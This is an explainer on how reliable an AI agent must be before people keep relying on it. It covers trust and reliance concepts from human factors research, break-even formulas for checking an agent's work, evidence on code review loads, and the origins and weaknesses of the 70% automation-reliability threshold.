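# How reliable an AI agent must be before people keep relying on it

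## What do reliability, trust and reliance mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as editing files or sending messages, to carry out a multi-step task for a user. When an agent fails, its users may keep giving it work, check it more closely, or go back to doing the job themselves. Researchers in human factors, the field concerned with how people work with machines, have studied this choice for decades in people using autopilots, alarms and factory controllers. They call such machines automation, meaning anything that does part of a task a person could do. Much of their vocabulary also applies to AI agents, but in everyday talk people tend to mix up its central terms (reliability, trust and reliance).

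Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm gives an agent a daily chore. Each morning the agent opens the invoices that arrived by email, copies the amounts into a spreadsheet, marks which customers have paid and sends a reminder to those who are late. The bookkeeper checks its work for the first few days and then stops. All seems well for ten working days, but on the eleventh the agent sends a stern reminder to a customer who paid a week earlier. The bookkeeper apologises to the customer, feels uneasy about the agent, and from then on reads every reminder before it goes out.

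Reliability is a property of the agent. In the older automation studies, it means the share of outputs that are correct, which by the bookkeeper's count is ten days out of eleven, or 91%. For agents, it also has to cover whether success is repeatable, robust and predictable. Trust is the bookkeeper's attitude towards the agent, which is now one of unease. Reliance is her behaviour, meaning which tasks she leaves to the agent and which she does herself. The agent was presumably the same software on day eleven as on day ten, so its reliability probably did not change, but her trust dropped within a minute. Her reliance fell only in part, since she still leaves the copying and drafting to the agent but now decides herself whether to send.

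Her trust on day ten also rested on weaker evidence than it may have seemed, since both a very good agent and a rather mediocre one could go ten days without failing. If failures are independent from day to day, an agent that fails one day in ten has about a 35% chance of doing so, and one that fails one day in four has about a 6% chance.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review article, gives the field's standard definition of trust: "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. ("Agent" here means whoever or whatever a person depends on, human or machine.) Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to act or the act itself. Lee and See put these in a sequence taken from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes,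 attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. The bookkeeper, for example, believes that the agent muddles paid and unpaid invoices. This makes her wary of it, so she intends to read its reminders, and on most days she does. Keeping the steps apart is useful because workload and self-confidence also change what people do with a machine, and a researcher who defines trust as behaviour will count their effects as trust.

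Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the automation can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add two refinements that are important for agents. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Someone who trusts a system that is right 70% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how far trust applies to a particular function at a particular time rather than to the whole system. If the bookkeeper's agent copies amounts almost perfectly but often misjudges who has paid, no single level of trust in the agent can be right for both jobs.

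People can lose trust in one part of a system and still trust the others. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Those operators could see where one controller ended and the next began, but an agent that does everything behind one chat window has fewer visible boundaries between its parts.

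The usual terms for how people behave towards automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Use is when the person in charge of the automation voluntarily switches it on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which shows up as poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, and they name false alarms as a common cause. Lee and See give examples of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. The corresponding terms for a single output are over-reliance, which means accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring output that is right.

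Outside the laboratory, reliance is usually a matter of degree, though laboratory studies often treat it as all or nothing. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed British rail signallers working with a system that sets routes for trains automatically. Signallers rarely turn the system off altogether, generally only in extreme disruption, but they often set a route before the system can, or disable it over one stretch of track. Balfe and colleagues count these interventions as disuse. That seems too broad, since a signaller who overrides a bad route is using the automation well. Likewise, when the bookkeeper reads the reminders, that is disuse only if the effort outweighs the benefit.

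### Using a system without trusting it

Suppose that on the last day of the quarter, the bookkeeper has forty of the agent's reminders to send and a meeting in ten minutes. She still thinks the agent mixes up its invoices, but she sends them all unread because she has no time to check. Her reliance on the agent has gone up since the day before, while her trust in it hasn't changed.

Experiments with AI advice give modest support for this. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with an AI's help. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement with the AI) to 1 (complete agreement), reliance averaged 0.49 over 280 estimates without time pressure and 0.55 over 280 with it. Participants' confidence in their own estimates barely changed. The difference in reliance is small, and these are raw averages.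 In the experiment in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people also relied more on AI advice when short of time, but they were worse at taking good advice and at keeping their own answer when the advice was wrong.

Balfe and colleagues describe older simulations of a pasteurisation plant in which participants turned to automation with low reliability when faults gave them too much to manage by hand.

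Lee and See point out that lack of time can also prevent reliance, because an operator may trust a system and intend to use it but not have time to set it up. Self-confidence affects reliance too. In one study they review, errors by a navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one, who had less knowledge of their own to use instead.

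People's trust in automation is only loosely linked to how much they rely on it. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence, its word for reliance, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A recent US Army experiment, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), had military aviators handle four simulated flight tasks at once, with automation available for each. Neither the aviators' general inclination to trust technology nor their trust in this system, rated after each trial, predicted how long they left the automation on. Whether the automation was 70% or 90%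 reliable made no significant difference either. The aviators' perceived workload did predict whether they accepted a prompt to switch it on. The experiment is weaker evidence than the review because it had only 17 aviators and four trials of about five minutes each, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust.

A low correlation between trust and reliance across people means that those who trust an agent more don't necessarily use it more. A trust questionnaire therefore can't replace a record of use, and heavy use of an agent is poor evidence that its users trust it. But a person's reliance may still fall when their own trust falls. Lee and See report that a time-series model of trust accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance in an earlier experiment.

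### Three thresholds

"How reliable must an agent be?" can mean three different things, and the bookkeeper's chore shows how widely the answers can differ. Suppose the chore takes her an hour by hand, and checking the agent's work takes ten minutes and catches every failure. When she catches a failure, she does the chore herself. If she doesn't check and the agent has failed, she spends five hours apologizing and fixing the resulting problems.

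The break-even success rate is the rate above which handing over the task takes the user less time than doing it alone. With these figures, and if she checks the agent's work, that rate is only one day in six.

In this example, the agent needs a much higher success rate before skipping the check is worthwhile. Skipping it saves ten minutes every day but loses four extra hours on each day the agent fails, so it saves time overall only if the agent fails on fewer than one day in 24, a success rate above about 96%. An agent that succeeds on 91% of days is well worth using, but its work still needs checking. Even above 96%, some failures will slip through, and they don't prove overtrust. Lee and See discuss the view that a person who monitors imperfectly may be sensibly balancing the effort of watching against the chance of a fault.

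The point at which people actually stop using the agent has to be observed in their behaviour, because it can't be calculated from costs. Lee and See found estimates of 90%, 70% and 60% for the reliability below which trust drops steeply, depending on the system and the setting, and concluded that no single level leads to disuse. The timing and consequences of a failure also matter, as do the user's expectations. If the wrongly chased customer had been the firm's largest, the bookkeeper might have stopped using the agent that afternoon, even with the same success rate.

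These thresholds may differ. The break-even point depends on how much time and money the task and the checking take. Whether it makes sense to stop checking depends mainly on how much harm an uncaught error would do, and when users quit depends on what they have seen the agent do and how they reacted. A bookkeeper who stops using the agent at 91% reliability gives up a real benefit, which is disuse. If she keeps using it but stops reading the reminders, that is misuse. The best-known finding in the field, that automation below about 70% reliability is worse than none, applies only to the break-even point.

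Software developers, many of whom use agents, seem to find them reliable enough to be worth using but not reliable enough to leave unchecked. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked in its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) how much respondents trust the output of AI tools or agents at work. Of about 14,300 who answered, 48% said they trust it when they can easily verify it, only 6.6% trust it for many tasks including important decisions, and 12% do not trust it for most work tasks. Yet 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents use them daily, according to the company's summary, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Developers also choose where to use AI, with 67% using it to write code in areas they know well and 20% using it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, where a mistake can reach customers. Because these figures are self-reported,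 they don't show how much checking developers actually do.

### From alarms to agents

Most of the research behind these terms was about simpler machines. Human factors researchers sort what automation does into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. An alarm performs the early functions and leaves the action to a person. The bookkeeper's agent performs all four many times in a morning.

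The number of steps matters because errors compound. If a task has twenty steps, each with a 99% chance of going right, and one slip spoils the result, the whole task succeeds only about 82% of the time. A user who watches any one step would almost always see it go right.

Checking afterwards also helps less when a system acts than when it only raises alarms. A person can ignore a false alarm after a brief distraction, but the bookkeeper can't unsend an email to a customer, even if she later finds a mistake in it. She has to check steps like that before the agent takes them, and the wait reduces the time the agent was meant to save.

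An agent's work is also more open-ended than the tasks in alarm studies, where a fault is either present or absent and the experimenter can count correct outputs. An instruction such as "Chase late payers, but politely" has no single correct output, and the success rate depends on who is judging and which customers are late that week. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between traditional automation, which repeats tasks by static rules or on command, and AI, which deals with uncertainty and makes decisions in novel situations. An agent's good record on last month's tasks is therefore weaker evidence about next month's than a smoke detector's record would be.

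Lee and See also point out that when a machine takes actions, rather than just giving information, its operator can learn how well it works only by relying on it. Someone who ignores a target-spotting aid still sees what it flags, but a bookkeeper who goes back to doing the invoices by hand no longer sees the agent's work and won't notice if the next version is better. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust doesn't fully recover when automation improves.

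Errors that stay hidden have the opposite effect. Such errors are not new, since one kept the Royal Majesty off course for 24 hours, but they can go unnoticed in more places in an agent's work. A wrong amount in a spreadsheet row looks just like a right one and may surface only at the end of the tax year. Lee and See note that people watch a trusted system less, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. The failure on day eleven was the first that a customer complained about, but the bookkeeper cannot know whether it was the agent's first without going back through two weeks of rows.

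## At what success rate does handing work to an agent pay?

The bookkeeper's thresholds came from comparing minutes, and the same comparison works for any task. It uses five quantities. The user needs H minutes to do the task alone, b minutes to brief the agent, and v minutes to check its output. A failure that nobody notices in time wastes L minutes, including the time to fix it. The agent's success rate is p, so it fails on 1 − p of tasks.

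### From costs to thresholds

Suppose that the user checks everything, that her check catches every failure, and that she then does the failed task by hand. She always pays for briefing and checking, but pays for the work itself only when the agent fails. A task therefore costs her b + v + (1 − p)H minutes on average, which is less than H when

p > (b + v)/H.

This is the break-even success rate with checking. L doesn't appear in it, because the check catches every failure before it can do damage.

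If she never checks, a task costs b + (1 − p)L on average. That beats doing the work by hand when

1 − p < (H − b)/L.

An agent can pass this test and still be worth checking. The briefing costs the same either way, so skipping the check saves time only when

(1 − p)(L − H) < v.

The left side is the extra time she loses by skipping the check, since she loses L minutes instead of H on each failed task. The right side is the checking time she saves.

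Suppose a task much like the bookkeeper's takes an hour by hand, five minutes to brief and ten minutes to check, and an unnoticed failure loses ten hours (H = 60, b = 5, v = 10, L = 600). With checking, the agent is worth using above a success rate of 25%. Without checking, it has to succeed more than 90.8% of the time. Checking remains the better choice until the success rate reaches about 98.1%. Between 90.8% and 98.1%, a user who never checks still saves time on average compared with working by hand, so she may feel no reason to change, although she would save more by checking.

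| Success rate | Minutes per task, with checking | Minutes per task, without checking | Average gap between failures, at one task per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 | 455 | under two days |
| 50% | 45 | 305 | 2 days |
| 75% | 30 | 155 | 4 days |
| 90% | 21 | 65 | 2 weeks |
| 95% | 18 | 35 | 4 weeks |
| 98% | 16.2 | 17 | 10 weeks |
| 99% | 15.6 | 11 | 20 weeks |
| 99.9% | 15.1 | 5.6 | about 4 years |

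The last column shows what a user experiences at each rate. At 95%, one task in 20 fails. Someone who delegates one task a day sees a failure about once a month, while someone who delegates 20 a day sees about one a day, so they will probably describe the same agent quite differently.

The thresholds move a long way when the costs change.

| Checking time (v) | Cost of an unnoticed failure (L) | Worth using with checking | Worth using without checking | Check worth dropping |
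|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 600 min | above 25% | above 90.8% | above 98.1% |
| 40 min | 600 min | above 75% | above 90.8% | above 92.6% |
| 10 min | 6,000 min | above 25% | above 99.1% | above 99.8% |
| 40 min | 6,000 min | above 75% | above 99.1% | above 99.3% |

When checking is slow, an agent must succeed more often before delegating with checks is worthwhile, but skipping the checks becomes worthwhile at a lower success rate. If checking took more than about 50 minutes in the original example, delegating with checks would never be the best option. The user would then do best to work by hand until the agent's success rate passes roughly 91%, and to delegate without checking after that. This applies to tasks where checking means redoing most of the work.

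*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does a similar calculation for a benchmark that OpenAI built from professional work in 44 occupations. Experts estimated that the tasks took them 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, so the break-even rate was about 28%. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work to a human professional's 12.5% of the time, so using it would have slowed the experts down. With o4-mini, at 29.1%, their speed would have stayed about the same, and with GPT-5, at 39%, they would have been 1.12 times as fast. These models are now old, but the break-even rate depends almost entirely on review time.

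Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what happens if the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. GPT-5's speed-up rises to 1.39, while using GPT-4o takes the expert more than twice as long as working alone. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the average total with retries is (b + v)/p, which falls below H once p passes the same break-even rate as before. Retrying therefore increases both the gain from an agent above that rate and the loss from one below it.

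Their measure of success is strict. When GPT-5's work lost to the professional's, other experts most often rated it acceptable but subpar, and many users would have kept it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recalculates the speed-up without assuming that every losing attempt needs a full redo, and gets a range from 1.12 to about 3.6 times. If an expert reviews everything, her reviewing time limits the speed-up. In the worked example the limit is four times as fast, because briefing and checking take a quarter of an hour even if the agent never fails.

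### Tasks with many steps

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% of twenty-step tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82%, as calculated earlier. Both rates are above the 25% break-even rate in the worked example, so both agents are worth using if their work is checked. An agent would need to get about 99.9% of steps right to reach 98.1%, the success rate at which the check is worth dropping.

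This arithmetic assumes that steps fail independently and that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. It therefore underestimates the success rate of agents that catch their own mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake on 5% of steps but fixes half of those mistakes completes about 60% of twenty-step tasks.

A user can also limit how much errors compound by checking earlier. If she checks the 95%-per-step agent only at the end, she redoes the whole hour's work 64% of the time, and the task takes her about 53 minutes on average. If she checks after every five steps instead, for the same total checking time, she redoes only any quarter that went wrong, and the average falls to about 29 minutes. Interruptions would offset some of that saving.

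A longer task can be worth delegating even when the agent is less likely to succeed at it. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models' win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, but success on a longer task also saves more time. A ten-hour job that takes fifteen minutes to brief and an hour to check breaks even at a success rate of only 12.5%.

### What the formulas leave out

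The most important assumption is that checking catches every failure. If it catches only four in five in the worked example, the break-even success rate with checking rises from 25% to 73%, because the user loses ten hours to each failure she misses. If she also wrongly rejects one good output in twenty and redoes it, the rate rises to about 75%. A weaker check is also less useful, so the success rate above which she should stop checking falls slightly, from 98.1% to 97.7% before counting wrong rejections.

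Lijo models checking as a search in which the user decides how long to look. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix if she finds it and ten hours if she doesn't. To minimise her total time, she should check for about 12 minutes if the agent errs on 10% of tasks, for about 4 minutes if it errs on 2%, and not at all if it errs on less than 0.85%. As long as the agent's error rate is above 0.85%, a better agent would save her time but wouldn't make the finished work more accurate, because she would check less and still miss errors on 0.85% of tasks. This is a prediction from a model, and it holds only approximately if she stops looking once she finds an error.

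Overestimating the agent's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. In the same example, a user who thinks the agent errs a tenth as often as it really does saves about 12 minutes of work per task, but loses 33 minutes overall because of the extra errors. A user who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses only about 7 minutes. Both figures assume the agent errs often enough that both users do at least a little checking.

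The formulas also leave out time spent supervising the agent, which includes answering its questions, approving its steps, and getting back into other work after each interruption. Users complain of "babysitting" agents for this reason. Twenty minutes of supervision would raise the break-even rate with checking from 25% to 58%. Supervision time is hard to measure, though. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that some developers found it hard to record time spent on a task because they often did unrelated work while an agent ran.

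People also make mistakes. If the user's own work contains a serious error 2% of the time, the success rate an unchecked agent needs to break even with her drops from 90.8% to 88.8%.

The person who decides whether to check an agent's work may not be the one who bears the consequences of a failure. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who weighs only the consequences for herself and an employer who bears others. Suppose an unnoticed failure wastes ten hours, of which the bookkeeper loses 100 minutes and her firm loses the rest. She saves time by dropping the check once the agent's success rate passes 75%, but the firm would want her to continue until it reaches 98.1%. She can therefore stop too early for the firm without being lazy or overconfident. Huang and colleagues also show that the best choice can switch abruptly between manual work,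 checked delegation and unchecked delegation, so two workers who differ only slightly in how well they spot errors may sensibly work in quite different ways.

### What checking costs in practice

Most measurements of checking come from software, where developers already review one another's work. A colleague usually reads each pull request, or proposed change to the code, before it is added.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record, covering 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The company met the goal in about ten months. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's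 load had doubled.

The company coped mainly by checking less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment throughout. The share that received automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

The evidence from He and colleagues is compatible with the company being right to check less, but doesn't show that it was. They found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which counts against a sudden fall in quality. But developers reverse a faulty change only if someone notices the fault. In the formulas, the most damaging failures are the ones that surface late, and He and colleagues had no data on incidents or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

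Each AI-written change seems to take somewhat more reviewing, though nobody has established how much. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. They found that changes the company labelled AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging and drew 9% more comments. The 20% is elapsed time, which includes waiting for a busy reviewer. They found no increase in rounds of review, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds. Reviewers surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported using different kinds of check on AI-written changes, in a different order, but not more kinds.

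Volume is the bigger problem. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82% of engineers reported spending less time writing code. On average, engineers reported spending less time on five of six tasks, all except reviewing. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review article, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which review time, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster than individual productivity. These figures come secondhand from a vendor, but they fit what He and colleagues saw.

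Older figures suggest that reviewing AI output was not always the main source of lost time. In METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, but took 19% longer overall than without AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and often reviewed, tested or edited the others before rejecting them.

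How well people check an agent's work may matter even more to the cost model than how long they take. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of about 200 developers, in which 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agent-written code and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible. If these developers are right, the 73% break-even success rate for a check that misses one failure in five is a better guide than the 25% rate for a perfect check.

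There is less evidence outside software. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI models on six kinds of document work from financial services, and asked how much output a person would have to check to keep remaining errors to 1%. The person would have to check all of it when a tool gave no indication of its confidence. When the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, the share fell to 49%, although errors stayed within the limit in only 17 of 20 setups. Citing sources and stating confidence did not make the tools more accurate (94.8% against 96.2%), but it left less to check because reviewers knew where to look.

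*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people should stop reviewing code altogether, because developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review while automated reviewers leave them fewer and fewer defects to find, so human review is no longer worth doing. This amounts to claiming that (1 − p)(L − H) has fallen below v. That is the right test, but the result depends on L as much as on the number of defects. If a missed defect wastes 100 hours and a check takes ten minutes, the defect rate after automated review has to be below about one in 600 before skipping the check saves time.

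*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns instead that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, which will push firms to use unverified output. In the formulas, a cheaper agent doesn't by itself justify dropping the check, because running the agent costs the same with or without it. But cheap output creates a queue for review, which makes each minute of a reviewer's time more valuable. If a minute of checking displaces work worth two minutes, the success rate at which the check is worth dropping falls from 98.1% to 96.3% in the worked example. The doubled load on the reviewers whom He and colleagues studied may have had this effect.

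### Does more autonomy call for more reliability?

Many people hold that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does without a person's approval, because someone who approves the work first can stop a failure, whereas an autonomous agent's failures take effect at once. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also recommends requiring more reliability as autonomy increases.

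In the worked example, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time cuts an hour's task to 21 minutes if the user checks its work. If she doesn't, the task takes her 65 minutes, slightly longer than doing it herself.

But the result depends on how much time an unnoticed failure wastes. If it wasted 100 minutes instead of 600, the user should stop checking once the agent's success rate passed 75%, so the 90% agent could work alone. If it wasted less than the hour the task takes by hand, checking wouldn't save time at any success rate. This is probably true of an agent that files newsletters into folders. An agent working alone needs to be more reliable mainly when its mistakes can grow or become irreversible before anyone sees them, which raises L.

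Human approval also protects the user only from the failures she catches, so an agent whose user approves nearly everything is in practice autonomous. With the 90% agent and ten-hour losses, a user who catches half the failures spends an average of 48 minutes per task, while one who catches a fifth spends 64, which is worse than working by hand and hardly better than not checking at all.

A user also needs to know that an agent has reached the required rate. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below a given level, the user must check a run of tasks and find no failures. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule for the length of that run, which is about three divided by the level. For the 98.1% threshold, that means 161 tasks in a row without a failure, or nearly eight months at one per working day. The bookkeeper's ten good days could rule out only failure rates above about 26%. If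 the developer replaces the agent's underlying model in the meantime, the bookkeeper has to start counting again.

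## What does the 70% threshold from human factors research show?

In the worked example, an agent was worth using once it succeeded on more than 25% of tasks, provided the user checked everything. The best-known threshold in human factors research is much higher, at about 70%. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) found that people tend to perform worse with a diagnostic aid than without one if the aid is right less often than that. A diagnostic aid judges the state of something, such as whether an engine has failed, and leaves a person to decide what to do. Researchers still cite the threshold. For example, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives it as 70–75%. But the threshold comes from a narrow set of experiments, and the evidence for the exact number is weak.

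### How Wickens and Dixon reached the figure

Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 comparisons from earlier studies, each between people doing a task with an imperfect aid and people doing it without one. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe the method in detail in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration. A study qualified only if users could see all the information the aid used and knew from training or instructions that it made mistakes. The study also had to report enough for Wickens and Dixon to work out the aid's reliability, meaning the share of its outputs that were correct.

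Each comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not significant. A few scored 2 or −2 because the study tested several levels of reliability, and people did significantly better or worse at one level than at another where their performance already differed from working unaided.

Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to the scores. The line rose with reliability and crossed zero, where an aid neither helps nor harms, at a reliability of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77). Because the line is straight, an aid that is right 69% of the time differs very little from one that is right 71% of the time. Reliability had a stronger effect when people were busy. Wickens and Dixon took this to mean that busy people relied on the aid despite its errors, to protect their performance on other tasks.

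The scores measure joint performance, such as how many failures the person and the aid catch together, or how well the person does a second task at the same time. They don't measure whether people would have kept using the aid. Participants in these experiments typically work with their assigned aid until the session ends.

### How firm is the number?

Rein and colleagues needed a standard for a tool that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. Controllers generally thought it raised too many false alerts. The researchers repeated the analysis with stricter rules, replacing the significance scores with effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between aided and unaided performance divided by the standard deviation, so it doesn't depend on how many people took part. They also dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison with unaided work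 and added three others, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. The line that fitted these best was

d = 7.11r − 4.64,

where r is the aid's reliability and d is the effect size. It crosses zero at r = 0.65, which looks like a confirmation of the original figure. But the 95% confidence interval for the crossover runs from 0.39 to 0.72, and reliability explained only 24% of the variation in effect size. Without two extreme results from one study, it explained 13%.

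A bigger problem is that only two of the 12 studies found any harm, and both came from the same research group and used similar simulated flight tasks. In the other ten, aids either helped or made no difference, so those studies show no point at which an aid switches from helping to harming. One of the ten tested an aid that was right 67% of the time in an artificial visual search, and it greatly improved performance, with effect sizes of about 3. In one of the two flight studies, an aid that was right 60% of the time and prone to false alarms greatly harmed performance, with effect sizes below −2. Such different results at similar levels of reliability suggest that the task matters at least as much as the reliability. The two studies that found harm measured performance on secondary tasks, which participants did alongside something more important.

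### Why the crossover should move

The reliability at which an aid starts to help should depend on how accurate people are without it. If someone can't tell when the aid is wrong, her accuracy on the cases where she follows it is the same as the aid's, so it helps only if it is right more often than she is alone. An aid that is right 70% of the time would help someone who is right 60% of the time alone and harm someone who is right 90% of the time.

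People can beat this simple rule if they and the aid catch different errors. In *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014), 65 engineering students did three simulated flight tasks at once, including watching four engine gauges for failures. Students without an alarm caught 73% of failures. Others had an alarm that caught 69% of failures and never sounded falsely. Together, they and the alarm caught 91%. If these students dealt with every failure the alarm flagged, they also caught about 70% of the ones it missed, almost the same rate as the unaided group.

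This took attention from the students with the worst alarm, who spent more and more time looking at the gauges over three ten-minute blocks. Their performance on a tracking task started as the best of any group but got worse while the other groups improved, and all the groups finished at about the same level. Onnasch and colleagues chose 69% to test the threshold, but the test isn't quite direct. Their figure is the share of failures that the alarm caught, while Wickens and Dixon's measure also counts the times an alarm is correctly silent, so an alarm that never sounds falsely would score higher on it.

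An aid of the same reliability can help or harm the same people depending on how busy they are. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and watching for system failures. Some had no alarm, some had a perfect one, and some had one that was 60% reliable and erred mostly in one direction.

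| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | 60% reliable, mostly false alarms | 60% reliable, mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

When the pilots had little else to do, even the poor alarms more than halved their response time. When a failure occurred while they were inspecting a target, pilots with the poor alarms detected far fewer failures than pilots with no alarms. The groups were small and each pilot saw only ten failures, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap at high workload is large.

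### Depending on bad aids and neglecting good ones

Wickens and Dixon found that people often kept depending on aids below the crossover, and compared this to clinging to a "concrete life preserver". If people ignored an aid whenever their own judgement was better, a bad one would do little more than distract them. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, explain that people may defer to automation because a problem seems hard, even when they could judge it better themselves. According to Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, such dependence can persist below about 75% reliability.

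This finding is evidence against reading the threshold as the point where people stop using an aid. If they stopped as soon as it became harmful, there would be much less harm to measure. But the finding doesn't show that people would keep using a harmful aid for months, because the experiments were short and many kept participants busy with other tasks.

People also underuse good aids. Pharmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students steered a simulated ship with an aid whose advice was right 87% of the time. The students followed the advice 71% of the time, and when they did, they passed the other ship at more than twice the distance than when they didn't. They followed 89% of its advice to turn right, as the collision rules they had learned prescribed, but only 63% of its advice to break those rules and turn left.

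People can lose the entire benefit of an aid that is well over 70% reliable by under-using it. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, showed 60 students blurred images, half of which contained the digit 3, and asked whether each one did. The researchers measured sensitivity, which is how well someone tells images with the digit from images without it. Some students saw a red or green cue before each image that was right about 81% of the time. After some practice, their sensitivity was 1.41 without cues and 1.46 with them, which is not a significant difference. Always following the cues would have given 1.93. Other students had cues that were right about 92% of the time, which raised their sensitivity from 1.18 to 2.39, but always following them would have given 3.03.

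*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports a similar pattern for an aid with a sensitivity of 3, which means it is about 93% correct if its two kinds of error are equally common. People combined the aid's judgements with their own less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

The crossover therefore depends partly on users' behaviour. People can benefit from even a poor aid if they follow it only when it is right, but those who ignore an aid get no benefit from it, however good it is.

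### False alarms and misses

Two aids with the same reliability can make different errors. A false alarm is a warning when nothing is wrong, and a miss is the absence of a warning when something is wrong. Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies warnings, proposed in 2001 and 2004 that people respond to these errors in two ways. He used "compliance" to mean acting on a warning and "reliance" to mean carrying on with other work when there is no warning. Research on alarms often uses "reliance" in this narrow sense, although acting on a warning is also relying on the system in the ordinary sense.

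In theory, false alarms should only make people less responsive to warnings, and misses should only make them less confident that nothing is wrong when the alarm is silent. If an alarm often sounds for no reason but has never missed a failure, its user has good reason to double-check its warnings but no reason to worry while it is quiet.

The weaker response to warnings is known as the cry-wolf effect. In the drone experiment, busy pilots whose alarm was perfect or prone to misses looked at the gauges about four seconds after it sounded. Those whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds, then spent several more seconds making sure the failure was real. Each failure lasted only 30 seconds, so slow pilots could easily fail to respond in time. The miss-prone alarm added to the work it was meant to reduce, as pilots who had it spent 19% of their looking time on the gauges, compared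 with 13% for pilots who had no alarm.

The two effects are less separate in practice than in theory. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students a tracking task and a gauge that was hard to read. Over 80 trials, half of which contained a failure, one group's alarm gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and another's had 32 misses and no false alarms, so both alarms were right 60% of the time.

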